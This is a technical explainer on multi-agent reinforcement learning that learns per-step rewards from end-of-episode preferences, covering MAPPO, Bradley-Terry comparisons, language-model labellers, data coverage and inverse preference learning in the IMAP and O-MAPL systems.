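# Learning per-step rewards from end-of-episode preferences in multi-agent reinforcement learning

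## The problem: one verdict for many steps and many agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment at once, and the task is cooperative when they all share one reward. Often nobody can score each move. A battle ends in a win or a loss, or an observer can say only which of two attempts went better. The algorithm must then work out, from one judgement at the end, what each agent should have done at each step.

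Suppose two agents are in a room with a closed door and a prize behind it. At the first step, agent 1 opens the door while agent 2 waits. At the second step, agent 2 collects the prize while agent 1 stands idle. The episode then ends, and the only feedback the team gets is "success", which doesn't identify which two of the four individual actions mattered.

### The task in symbols

At each step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, which in the example covers where everyone stands and whether the door is open. Agent $i$ receives only a local observation $o_i$ of that state and picks an action $a_i$. The actions of all $n$ agents form the joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance, and gives the team a single reward $R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$.

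A trajectory $\sigma$ is the full record of states and joint actions in one episode. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$R(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$$

*Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99 for its system, IMAP, so a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37 per cent of its value. If the door team receives a reward of 1 for succeeding at the second step and 0 for everything else, the successful trajectory has a return of 0.99.

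An agent's policy assigns a probability to each action, given what that agent has observed. Training aims to find a set of policies, one per agent, with the highest expected return.

- The V-function, $V(s)$, is the return to expect from state $s$ onwards if everybody follows the current policies.
- The Q-function, $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$, is the return to expect if the team first takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ and follows its policies after that.
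- The advantage is the difference, $A(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - V(s)$. It measures how much better an action is than what the team does on average in that state.

Suppose agent 1 currently opens the door half the time, and agent 2 always collects the prize once the door is open. At the start, $V$ is 0.495, half of 0.99. Opening the door has a Q-value of 0.99, so its advantage is 0.495, while leaving it shut has an advantage of −0.495. At the second step, with the door open, success is certain, so $V$ and $Q$ are both 1 and collecting the prize has an advantage of zero. Advantage measures how much an action improves on the current policy, so agent 2 gets no credit for collecting the prize, which it already does every time.

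Most work on cooperative teams uses centralised training with decentralised execution. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) describes the learning algorithm as free to use all agents' observations, and possibly the true state, during training, while the policies must run without that privileged information. In a simulator, the algorithm can have access to everything, whereas a robot in the field has its own sensors and perhaps a poor radio link. The true state may be unavailable even during training, and the IMAP implementation uses all the agents' concatenated observations instead.

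### Credit over time and credit among agents

A reward is dense if it comes at every step and sparse if it comes only when the episode ends. Bui and colleagues distinguish two difficulties that a sparse reward creates for a team.

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of finding which joint actions in a trajectory produced the result. For the door team, this means deciding how much credit to give the first step (open, wait) and how much to give the second (idle, collect). A rule that credits only the last step before the verdict would give the first step nothing, even though the team could not have collected the prize without opening the door.

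Multi-agent credit assignment is the problem of finding which agents in a joint action were responsible for the outcome. At the first step, the opening mattered and the waiting did not. At the second step, the collecting mattered.

An algorithm can solve either problem and fail at the other. It may correctly identify the first step as the turning point but reinforce agent 2's waiting along with agent 1's opening the door. Or it may correctly rate agent 1 as useful to the team without linking that to the step where it opened the door, and so reinforce agent 1's standing idle too. The algorithm cannot tell from the successful episode alone which of the four actions mattered, because they all occur in it together. It has to compare that episode with others, including some where agent 1 left the door shut and some where agent 2 did something else at the first step and the team still succeeded.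 Such contrasts turn up quickly with two agents and two steps, but ten agents over fifty steps make 500 individual actions per verdict, and most of the informative contrasts will never occur by chance.

### How MAPPO learns, and where a late reward hurts it

IMAP builds on the policy-learning algorithm MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation). *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) adapts PPO, a common single-agent method, to teams with few changes. On four families of cooperative games, it mostly matched or beat more specialised methods with a similar amount of experience. MAPPO trains two kinds of neural network, actors and a critic. An actor is an agent's policy and takes that agent's local observation as input. The critic estimates $V(s)$ from global information, but it is used only in training, so execution stays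 decentralised. Agents of the same kind can share one actor network; otherwise each has its own.

Training runs in rounds. The team plays a batch of episodes, the algorithm estimates an advantage for every step, and each actor then shifts probability towards actions with positive advantage and away from those with negative advantage. The shift has a soft limit. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. The actor maximises

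$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where clip cuts $\rho$ off at the two bounds. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, agent 1 gains from raising its probability of opening the door from 0.5 to 0.6, and gains nothing more beyond that in this round. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the original PPO paper, describes the result as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective. A small bonus for randomness usually goes with it, to keep the actors exploring, and a similar clip restrains the critic as it learns to predict returns. Yu and colleagues suspect that clipping matters more in teams than elsewhere, because every agent is learning against teammates who are themselves changing, and smaller steps make for a steadier target. Their advice is to keep $\epsilon$ below 0.2. (IMAP uses exactly 0.2.)

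All of this depends on the advantage estimates. MAPPO gets them by generalised advantage estimation, a technique from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). It starts from the critic's one-step error,

$$\delta_t = R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is positive when a step turned out better than the critic's estimate. The advantage estimate adds up this error and all later ones, with shrinking weights:

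$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count in the sum. At $\lambda = 0$ only the immediate error counts, so the estimate is steady but fully exposed to the critic's mistakes. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate values cancel, leaving the return that actually followed minus $V(s_t)$. The critic's mistakes about later states then have no effect, but the estimate varies with every chance event in the rest of the episode. IMAP uses $\lambda = 0.95$.

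With an accurate critic, this procedure handles the door well. The first step's error is $0 + 0.99 \times 1 - 0.495 = 0.495$, which is the true advantage of opening. But an accurate critic is hard to get when the reward comes only at the end. If the critic still outputs zero everywhere, every error before the last step is zero, and the only signal is the final reward, multiplied by $0.99 \times 0.95$ for each step back in time. Fifty steps before the end, less than 5 per cent of it is left. Worse, the amount a step receives depends only on how late it came, not on what any agent did. The critic does improve over many episodes, but it needs both successes and failures to learn from, and a team that starts out incompetent on a hard task may produce only failures.

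Dividing credit among agents is a separate problem that even a perfect critic does not solve. Standard MAPPO gives every actor the same team advantage, so when agent 1 opens the door, agent 2 also receives +0.495 for waiting. Over very many episodes this error averages out, because agent 2 waits just as often when agent 1 leaves the door shut and the advantage is −0.495. In a batch of realistic size it does not, and each agent's learning signal is noisy because it also reflects its teammates' good and bad moves. Bui and colleagues call this shared advantage the key shortcoming of standard MAPPO.

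### Comparing attempts instead of scoring steps

One remedy is to write a dense reward by hand, such as half a point for opening the door and half for taking the prize, but this often goes wrong. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) give two reasons in *O-MAPL*, a paper on learning from stored team data: reward design can take extensive engineering, and learning algorithms can exploit the reward, reaching high returns through unwanted behaviour. For example, if agent 1 earns half a point every time it opens the door, it can keep opening and shutting the door, and the team may never take the prize. Imitating experts avoids the need for a reward but takes a large amount of expert play, which is costly to collect.

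A comparison asks less of the judge. Someone who could not say what opening a door is worth at step 14 can still look at two attempts and pick the better one. To learn from such choices an algorithm needs a link between them and rewards, and nearly all the work in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. The probability that a judge prefers trajectory $\sigma_1$ to trajectory $\sigma_2$ is

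$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R(\sigma_1)} + e^{R(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2))}}$$

With returns of 3 and 2, the judge picks the better trajectory with probability $20.09 / (20.09 + 7.39)$, or about 0.73. Equal returns give 0.5, and a gap of 5 gives more than 0.99. The model fits a judge who perceives each return with some random error, so mistakes are common when the returns are close and become rare as the gap grows.

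To learn rewards, the algorithm uses the formula in reverse. It starts from the recorded choices and searches for a reward function under which they would have been likely. The formula depends only on the difference between the two returns, so returns of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, and no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level. The O-MAPL version adds up the rewards without discounting, while the IMAP version discounts them, so if two trajectories earn the same single reward, the one that earns it sooner has the higher return.

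The formula uses only each trajectory's total reward, so a single comparison can't show which steps or agents earned it. If the successful door episode has an undiscounted return of 1, that 1 may fall entirely on the first step, entirely on the second, or half on each, and the probability of preferring this episode to a failed one stays the same. The two agents may also divide each step's share in any way without changing that probability. Comparing many different trajectories narrows the possibilities, since the same action in the same state must earn the same reward wherever it occurs. The rest has to come from structure that designers build into the learner. O-MAPL and IMAP both combine inverse preference learning, which fits a Q-function to the comparisons and derives the step rewards from it, with value decomposition, which builds the team's value from one value per agent.

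### Two test beds

SMACv2 is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls one army unit, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. A unit can move, stop or attack a particular enemy. It has a limited field of view and no explicit way to communicate with its teammates. Battles range from 5 against 5 to 20 against 23 units, for each of the game's three races. Good play involves coordination that makes credit hard to assign. In kiting, for instance, a unit lures enemies into chasing it while keeping its distance, and it may contribute a lot to a victory even when other units did most of the damage.

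Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2 because its predecessor, SMAC, had become too predictable. They trained policies whose only inputs were the agent's identity and the current step number, and these could learn to play reasonably well on all but four of the old maps, largely by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. SMACv2 therefore randomizes unit types and starting positions in every episode and gives units the sight and attack ranges of the real game. The same kind of policy learned nothing useful on any of its maps. Credit in SMACv2 has to depend on the situation, whereas in a fixed battle it can be enough to learn that attacking at step 12 is good. For the sparse version of the task, Bui and colleagues give the team a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and no other reward.

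*FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) introduced Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which takes robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator and divides each robot's body among several agents, each controlling its own joints. HalfCheetah, a running robot with six motors, can be split into two agents with three joints each or six agents with one. Hopper, a hopping robot, is split into three agents with one joint each. Peng and colleagues justify splitting a single body by pointing to slow or noisy connections inside real robots, and to the value of limbs that keep working when communication between them fails. The actions are continuous joint torques, whereas StarCraft agents choose from a short list of discrete actions.

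The robots' usual reward is dense, for example forward speed at every step. Bui and colleagues make it sparse by withholding it during the episode and giving the accumulated total at the final step. The verdict is a graded score, so two runs will rarely tie, while any two StarCraft victories count the same. It is also harder than in StarCraft to see what each agent contributed. All the joints move at every step, and each one's effect depends on what the others are doing at that moment. If one run covers twice the distance of another, the distance doesn't show whether the front leg or the back leg made the difference.

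## Collecting the comparisons

A preference pair consists of two trajectories and a label marking the better one. Whoever builds the dataset has to decide which trajectories to pair and who or what labels them. They can also skip comparisons and fit step rewards to the final score, if there is one.

### Who gives the label

The cheapest way to label comparisons is with a rule. In the rule-based version of IMAP, a program compares two episodes and marks the one with the higher final reward as preferred. For O-MAPL, Bui and colleagues took stored episodes from datasets of known quality, such as "poor", "medium" and "expert", and marked the episode from the better dataset as preferred, regardless of its final reward. They sampled 2,000 pairs for each StarCraft task and 1,000 for each robot task.

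O-MAPL's rule must mislabel some pairs, since expert teams sometimes lose and poor ones sometimes do well by luck. The rule could also mislead a reward model, a network that learns to predict rewards from the labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that expert teams often cooperate in a fixed way from the first step. A reward model can learn to recognize that habit without ever learning what wins. Labels that depend only on who was playing seem especially likely to cause this.

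People can judge things that nobody has managed to write into a rule, but they are slow and expensive. When Bui and colleagues published O-MAPL in 2025, they knew of no human-labelled preference data for multi-agent reinforcement learning, and neither of their systems used human judges. Zhang and colleagues simulated a judge with a script that rescales the true returns and draws each label at random from the Bradley-Terry model. With their settings, the script picks the right label more than 99 per cent of the time when two returns differ by one standard deviation, and about 62 per cent of the time when they differ by a tenth of that. Its mistakes are therefore the kind expected under the Bradley-Terry model, whereas IMAP's rule on final rewards never makes any.

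The remaining option is to have a language model compare the episodes. For O-MAPL, Bui and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label pairs of StarCraft episodes from descriptions of the game state. O-MAPL won more often with these labels than with the rule's on 18 of 19 maps, and the average gain over all 19 was 3.4 percentage points. The reported spread on most maps is around 20 points, so the difference on any one map means little, but such a consistent gain is unlikely to be luck. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the preferred episodes without learning a reward, did better with GPT-4o's labels on all 19 maps, which suggests that GPT-4o picked out better play. However, the rule was crude, and one that looked at results would be a stronger baseline.

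### Comparing attempts or fitting the score

If every episode comes with a numerical return, there is an obvious alternative to comparison. A network can predict a reward $\hat{r}$ for each step, and training can push the sum of these predictions towards the return that the team actually got, by minimising

$$\sum_{\sigma} \Big( R(\sigma) - \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) \Big)^2$$

AREL (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) and STAS (Chen and colleagues, 2024) are two examples of return regression for teams. Both divide the return over time steps and agents using attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh different parts of its input against each other.

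Regression uses the size of the return, whereas a preference label records only which attempt scored higher. The label is the same for scores of 10 and 9 as for scores of 10 and 0.

In the paper on IMAP, Bui and colleagues give two reasons for comparing anyway. The first is that regression on noisy returns is brittle, and preferences are a more robust signal. This is plausible when some returns are extreme. If most attempts score around 10 and a glitch gives one of them 1,000, that attempt will dominate the squared error, but in a comparison it counts the same as any other winner. The second is that regression methods often ignore how the environment responds to actions and how agents affect each other. But this is an argument for learning a Q-function, which could also be fitted to numerical returns.

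Their experiments leave this question open because the baselines include neither AREL nor STAS. The closest baseline, SL-MAPPO, learns an explicit reward model, but it too learns from preferences.

Comparisons omit the size of the gap between two scores, and how much that matters depends on the labeller. A Bradley-Terry judge will sometimes pick 9 over 10 but practically never 0 over 10, so a learner can estimate the gap from the error rate over many judgements. A rule that never errs provides only the order, which may not be enough when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one plan always scores 9, and another scores 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. The safe plan has the higher average, 9 against 5. But a learner that knows only the order of the three scores could value 0 at 0, 9 at 1 and 10 at 10, and then the gamble has the higher average, 5 against 1.

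When a game has only two outcomes, such as StarCraft episodes that end in +1 or −1, a preference for the win keeps all the information in the scores, because only their order matters. Preferences lose information in tasks with graded scores, such as those with the MuJoCo robots.

### How many pairs are informative

With wins and losses the trouble is ties. Say the team wins with probability $p$, and a program picks two episodes at random. The chance that the first is a win and the second a loss is $p(1-p)$, and the reverse is equally likely, so the share of pairs with a better and a worse attempt is

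$$2p(1-p)$$

When the team wins 5 per cent of its games, 9.5 per cent of pairs contain one win and one loss. This share peaks at 50 per cent when the team wins half its games, and falls back to 9.5 per cent at a win rate of 95 per cent. If the team never wins, there are no such pairs, and the team can't learn from the rule how to win.

Most random pairs are ties, but this matters little when a rule judges the pairs, because a program can find the mixed ones with very little computation. It matters a lot when a human judge is paid by the pair. The share of mixed pairs also overstates how much information they hold, because they overlap heavily. In a batch of 100 episodes with 5 wins, 475 of the 4,950 possible pairs contain a win and a loss, but they all reuse the same 5 wins, so they hold far less information than 475 unrelated comparisons would.

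IMAP draws its pairs from the batch it has just collected, so a batch with no wins adds no comparisons if the rule discards ties. For a team that wins 1 per cent of its games, a batch of 32 episodes contains a win just over a quarter of the time. A preference rule can therefore make better use of wins once they occur, but the team still has to find its first win by chance.

The IMAP paper is inconsistent about ties. Its definition of the preference data favors the first trajectory if its return is greater than or equal to the second's, so ties go to the first. The implementation description and the appendix require a strictly higher reward, and the pseudocode leaves out pairs without a preference.

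At a 5 per cent win rate, 90.5 per cent of the labels in the first version would depend only on the order in which the attempts are listed. If that order is random, these labels do limited harm, because tied pairs go each way about half the time and the Bradley-Terry model fits an even split best by giving both attempts the same return. For two losses, that is correct judging by the outcome alone. But in a limited sample the split is rarely exactly even, and the learner will fit some of that noise. Counting each tie as half a preference in each direction has the same effect without that noise.

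### What the language model gets to see

A labeller that looks beyond the result can distinguish between two losses. In IMAP, the language model adds this ability. The main version uses Qwen-4B, a small Alibaba model that can run locally.

The sample prompt describes a battle of five marines against six. It assigns the model the role of judge and includes a summary of each attempt: the final health of every unit, the number of deaths on each side, the total health left and the number of steps. The instructions are to prefer attempts that preserve the allies' health and reduce the enemy's, and to prefer the shorter one if they are otherwise similar. The model answers 1 or 2, or 0 if it can't decide.

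| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Allied deaths (of 5) | 3 | 5 |
| Enemy deaths (of 6) | 5 | 4 |
| Allied health left | 0.133 | 0.000 |
| Enemy health left | 0.040 | 0.320 |
| Steps | 28 | 23 |

Neither attempt killed all six enemies, so a rule that counts only victories would call this a tie. The summary clearly shows that the first attempt came much closer. This kind of label can help a team that has never won learn how to win.

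Bui and colleagues argue that a language model can also judge finer points, such as whether the units kept formation or coordinated their manoeuvres. But the sample prompt doesn't give the model enough information to do this. Every figure except the episode length comes from the final state, so the model can't distinguish two attempts that ended the same way, however differently the team played. The list of surviving units is also a poor guide to which units contributed, since one that drew enemy fire for the whole battle may well have died.

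It is also unclear how much of the benefit needs a language model. Subtracting the enemy's remaining health from the allies' gives +0.093 for the first attempt and −0.320 for the second, so one line of code is enough to identify the obviously better attempt here. The experiments don't include such a rule, so they can't separate the effect of the model's judgement from that of the extra information in the summary. The rule would be a hand-written measure of progress, with the usual risk that a team learns to protect its health instead of winning, but the prompt's instructions carry the same risk.

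The approach also does not work everywhere. Bui and colleagues did not use a language model for the robots because they found it hard to turn raw joint readings into a meaningful prompt.

### A better labeller helps less than a bad one hurts

Bui and colleagues trained IMAP with three labellers on the 5-against-5 map for each StarCraft race to see how much the choice of model matters. Two of the labellers are Google's Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 4 billion parameters. The figures are average win rates in per cent over five training runs, next to those for the plain rule based on wins and losses.

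| Labeller | Protoss | Terran | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-270m | 30.95 | 32.71 | 27.83 |
| Plain rule | 44.00 | 46.84 | 42.14 |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.08 | 51.71 | 42.74 |
| Qwen-4B | 48.34 | 55.53 | 43.82 |

The team did 13 to 14 points worse on every map with the smallest model than with the rule, even though the model's prompt contained more information than the rule used. With the best model, the team did better by about 5 points for Protoss, almost 9 for Terran and less than 2 for Zerg. The standard deviations between runs were 3 to 5 points, so the Zerg gain could easily be chance.

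Bui and colleagues conclude that even the smallest model gives a better signal than the baselines, but a baseline beat that model on two of the three maps. SL-MAPPO did so for Terran, with a win rate of 38.11 per cent, and Online-IPL did so for Zerg, with 28.23 per cent. Bui and colleagues also describe Qwen-4B as consistently the best, but Gemma3-4B is slightly ahead for Protoss.

They didn't check the labels directly, for example by counting how often each model ranked a loss above a win. My best guess is that such errors are the mechanism, though the win rates alone can't confirm it.

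The rule always ranks a win against a loss correctly, so an easy safeguard would be to use it for those pairs and the language model only for ties. IMAP doesn't do this.

### Which attempts the data must contain

Even perfect labels are not enough if the dataset contains the wrong attempts. Zhang and colleagues study this problem using stored data from games where each player has its own reward and its own label for every pair. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies where no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

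Data that covers the best policy is enough with a single agent, but Zhang and colleagues prove that with several players, even plenty of equilibrium play isn't enough. Their proof uses two small games. In both, the first player chooses top or bottom and wants a high payoff, while the second chooses left or right and wants a low one.

| First player | Second player | Payoff in game A | Payoff in game B | In the data? |
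|---|---|---|---|---|
| top | left | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| top | right | 1 | 0 | no |
| bottom | left | 0 | 1 | no |
| bottom | right | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |

In game A the equilibrium is top and left. If the first player switches to bottom, its payoff drops to 0, and if the second switches to right, it concedes 1. In game B the equilibrium is bottom and right, for the same reasons. The data covers both equilibria, but the two attempts it contains have a payoff of 0.5 in either game. Each label is therefore equally likely to favor either attempt, and an algorithm can't learn which game it is in, however many labels it gets. If it settles on top and left, it will be right in game A, but in game B each player could gain 0.5 by switching. Randomizing between actions doesn't help either, because whatever the algorithm chooses, the players' possible gains add up to at least 0.5 in one of the two games.

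The missing rows are those where a single player departs from the equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues use the term "unilateral coverage" for data that includes all such departures. They prove that it is enough to find an approximate equilibrium, although the algorithm in their proof is too slow for practical use. Unilateral coverage requires much less than covering every joint action. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, and only 90 of them differ from a given one in a single agent's choice.

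A cooperative team is a different case because its members share one reward. With centralised training, the team resembles a single agent that chooses joint actions, so data on the best joint policy may be enough to reproduce it. Assigning credit requires more data. To tell whether the team got the prize because agent 1 opened the door or because agent 2 waited, the learner needs one-agent deviations, which are episodes in which only one of the two acts differently.

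Zhang and colleagues also tested different mixtures of data, mostly on cooperative tasks. The effect was largest in Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare and serve dishes in a small kitchen. Each dataset had 960 episodes, and the one-agent deviations came from pairing an expert with a less trained partner.

| Share of episodes in the data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All expert | 3.36 |
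| 3/4 expert, 1/4 random | 35.26 |
| 1/2 expert, 1/4 one-agent deviations, 1/4 random | 221.80 |
| 1/4 each of expert, one-agent deviations, less trained teams, random | 238.89 |

Expert data alone was nearly useless, probably because the episodes were all about equally good and comparing them gave little information. Adding random play helped somewhat, but scores varied enormously between runs. When some of the expert episodes were replaced with episodes in which one agent deviated from expert play, the trained agents went from failing to playing well.

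The results for the other tasks are less clear-cut. In a game where two agents have to tell each other where to go, some random play was essential, but adding one-agent deviations didn't help further. In a simple task where agents spread out over several landmarks, all the mixtures did about equally well. In a chase that demands precise movement, a larger share of expert play mattered more than variety.

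Thin coverage also makes bad labels more harmful. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how far the learned policies can be from equilibrium when an attacker rewrites a fraction $\epsilon$ of the dataset. The limit grows almost in proportion to $\epsilon$ if the data covers every direction in which policies could differ, but with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ if it covers only an equilibrium and its one-agent deviations. Leaving constants aside, corrupting 1 per cent of the data adds about 0.01 to the limit in the first case and 0.1 in the second. These guarantees assume that rewards are linear in known features. They also allow for the worst a deliberate attacker could do, so a careless labeller may do less damage.

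## Recovering a reward for every step

Each comparison shows which episode went better, but MAPPO requires a reward at every step. A learner can either train a network that outputs this reward directly or, as in inverse preference learning (IPL), train a Q-function and calculate the reward from it.

### Training a reward network

The direct method starts with a network $\hat{R}(s, \mathbf{a})$ that predicts a reward for any state and joint action. The algorithm adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable under the Bradley-Terry model. With the preferred trajectory written first, it maximises

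$$\sum_{(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)} \ln P_{\hat{R}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2)$$

The derivative of this sum shows how one preference affects the reward at each step. If the network currently gives the recorded choice a probability of $P$, the pair pushes the reward at step $t$ of the winning trajectory up by an amount proportional to $\gamma^t(1-P)$, and the reward at step $t$ of the losing one down by the same amount. Apart from the discount, every step of the winner gets the same push, regardless of how much it helped. For an action that appears equally often in winners and losers, the pushes cancel out, while an action that appears mostly in winners builds up a positive reward.

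Once the network is trained, an ordinary learning algorithm uses its predictions as if they were the real reward. SL-MAPPO, a baseline in IMAP, does this with MAPPO.

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, object to the extra network because someone has to choose its size, its learning rate and when to stop training it. The network underfits if training stops too early and overfits if it runs too long. Finding the right stopping point usually takes a separate set of comparisons, which are expensive to collect. Any errors in the reward then pass into the critic, and from there into the policy. In the IMAP paper, Bui and colleagues object to the method, as they do to return regression, because it ignores how the environment responds to actions.

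### Reading the reward off a Q-function

IPL avoids the extra network because a Q-function already contains the reward. The version it uses comes from "soft" reinforcement learning, where the agent maximises its return minus a charge for departing from a reference policy $\mu$, such as the policy that produced the data. A parameter $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Q-Learning*, give the value of a state under the best policy for this objective as

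$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \mu(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\, e^{Q(s, \mathbf{a})/\beta}$$

$V(s)$ is a log-sum-exp of the Q-values, a smoothed maximum over the actions. The best policy takes each action with probability $\mu(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - V(s))/\beta}$, so actions whose Q-value is above $V(s)$ are more likely than under $\mu$.

The soft Bellman equation says that the Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

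$$Q(s, \mathbf{a}) = R(s, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

Moving one term to the other side gives the reward:

$$R(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

The right-hand side is the inverse soft Bellman operator, and the result is the implicit reward. IPL substitutes this expression for $\hat{R}$ in the Bradley-Terry formula and trains $Q$ to fit the comparisons.

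As an example, we can treat the door team from the beginning as a single agent that picks joint actions. We assume it has two options at each step and has tried both equally often, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The Q-values below are invented. If the door stays shut, the team can gain nothing more, so the next state has value 0.

| State | Joint action | Q | V of this state | V of next state | Implicit reward |
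|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door shut | open it | 1.5 | 1.01 | 1.43 | 0.08 |
| Door shut | leave it | 0 | 1.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Door open | collect | 2 | 1.43 | 0 | 2 |
| Door open | do nothing | 0 | 1.43 | 0 | 0 |

The value of the open room is $\log\big((e^2 + e^0)/2\big) = 1.43$. Opening the door has a Q-value of 1.5, but $0.99 \times 1.43 = 1.42$ of that comes from what the team can do afterwards, which leaves a reward of 0.08 for the step itself. If training raised this Q-value to 2.42 and changed nothing else, the reward for opening the door would be 1.

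Each soft Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, and vice versa. This makes IPL possible, but it also weakens the argument that IPL takes better account of the environment. The Bradley-Terry likelihood depends only on the rewards, so a reward function has the same likelihood however it was learned. Hejna and Sadigh prove that, under suitable conditions, IPL converges to the best policy for the reward that best fits the comparisons, after a penalty on large rewards. A reward network with the same penalty would have the same target. In principle, both methods search the same set of rewards, so any advantage of IPL must come from how real networks train and generalise.

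### Keeping V consistent with Q

The formula for $V$ has one term for every joint action, which is far too many for a large team and infinitely many for robot joints. Garg and colleagues avoid the sum by training $V$ as a separate network with the extreme-V loss:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{z} - z - 1\big], \qquad z = \frac{Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - V(s)}{\beta}$$

The average runs over states and actions in the data, so the algorithm never has to evaluate an action that nobody took. The loss is zero when $V$ equals $Q$, and it is lopsided. If $Q$ is above $V$ by $2\beta$ the loss is 4.39, but if it is below by the same amount the loss is only 1.14. As a result, $V$ settles above the average Q-value. Setting the derivative with respect to $V$ to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{(Q-V)/\beta}] = 1$, or

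$$V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}}\big[e^{Q(s, \mathbf{a})/\beta}\big]$$

With Q-values of 2 and 0 in equal numbers, $V$ is 1.05 at $\beta = 10$, 1.43 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.93 at $\beta = 0.1$. $V$ moves from the mean towards the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks.

Garg and colleagues derived this loss by assuming that errors in Q-values follow a Gumbel distribution, the skewed distribution that the largest of many random numbers tends towards. This is a natural guess because Q-learning repeatedly takes the maximum of noisy estimates. In their measurements on a simulated running robot, the Gumbel distribution fitted the errors better than a normal distribution did.

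O-MAPL and IMAP alternate between two updates. The first holds $V$ fixed and changes the Q-functions and mixing weights to fit the comparisons. The second holds $Q$ fixed and updates $V$ to reduce the extreme-V loss.

The loss converges to an average over the joint actions in the data, as Garg and colleagues show and *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) also notes. The IMAP paper defines $V$ with a plain sum over joint actions and wrongly says that the loss converges to it. Bui and colleagues give the correct weighted version in the O-MAPL paper. The two versions differ only by a constant if every joint action is equally common. Otherwise, $V$ depends on how often the team took each action.

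This matters more for IMAP than for O-MAPL, because O-MAPL's data is fixed while IMAP's comes from a team whose behaviour keeps changing. Suppose the door team at first collects the prize in 10 per cent of its visits to the open room. With the Q-values in the table, the room is then worth 0.49, and the implicit reward for opening the door is 1.01. If the team later collects the prize in 90 per cent of its visits, the room is worth 1.91 and the reward for opening the door drops to −0.39, although no Q-value has changed. Further updates of $Q$ can restore the fit to the comparisons, but until then MAPPO's critic is learning from a reward that has shifted. Hejna and Sadigh report a similar problem with a single agent, where the implicit reward and the policy both change during training, which sometimes made learning less stable than with a fixed reward.

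### What the comparisons leave open

The implicit reward contains an average over possible next states. In practice, both O-MAPL and IMAP use the next observation that actually occurred in the episode. This makes the discounted score of a trajectory with $T$ steps easy to simplify, because each step subtracts the value of the state where the following step begins. Adding and subtracting $\gamma^t V(s_t)$ at each step gives

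$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[Q(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big] = V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[Q(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) - V(s_t)\big] - \gamma^T V(s_T)$$

For the successful door episode, the left side is $0.08 + 0.99 \times 2 = 2.06$. The right side is the sum of 1.01 for the starting state, 0.49 for the advantage of opening and 0.56 for the discounted advantage of collecting. There is nothing to subtract at the end, so the right side is also 2.06.

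If two trajectories start in the same state, $V(s_0)$ cancels in the comparison. If $V$ is also zero once the episode is over, the last term disappears. The comparison then depends only on the advantages, so it gives no information about the values of the states in between.

The last term depends on $V$ at the final observation. No action follows that observation, and IMAP's pseudocode has no special case for the final step, so the extreme-V loss never trains $V$ there. Unless the code sets this value to zero, the network extrapolates it, and the result affects which trajectory scores higher. In O-MAPL, the intermediate values also don't cancel completely, because the score sums rewards without discounting while the reward formula contains $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, one per cent of each intermediate value stays in the total.

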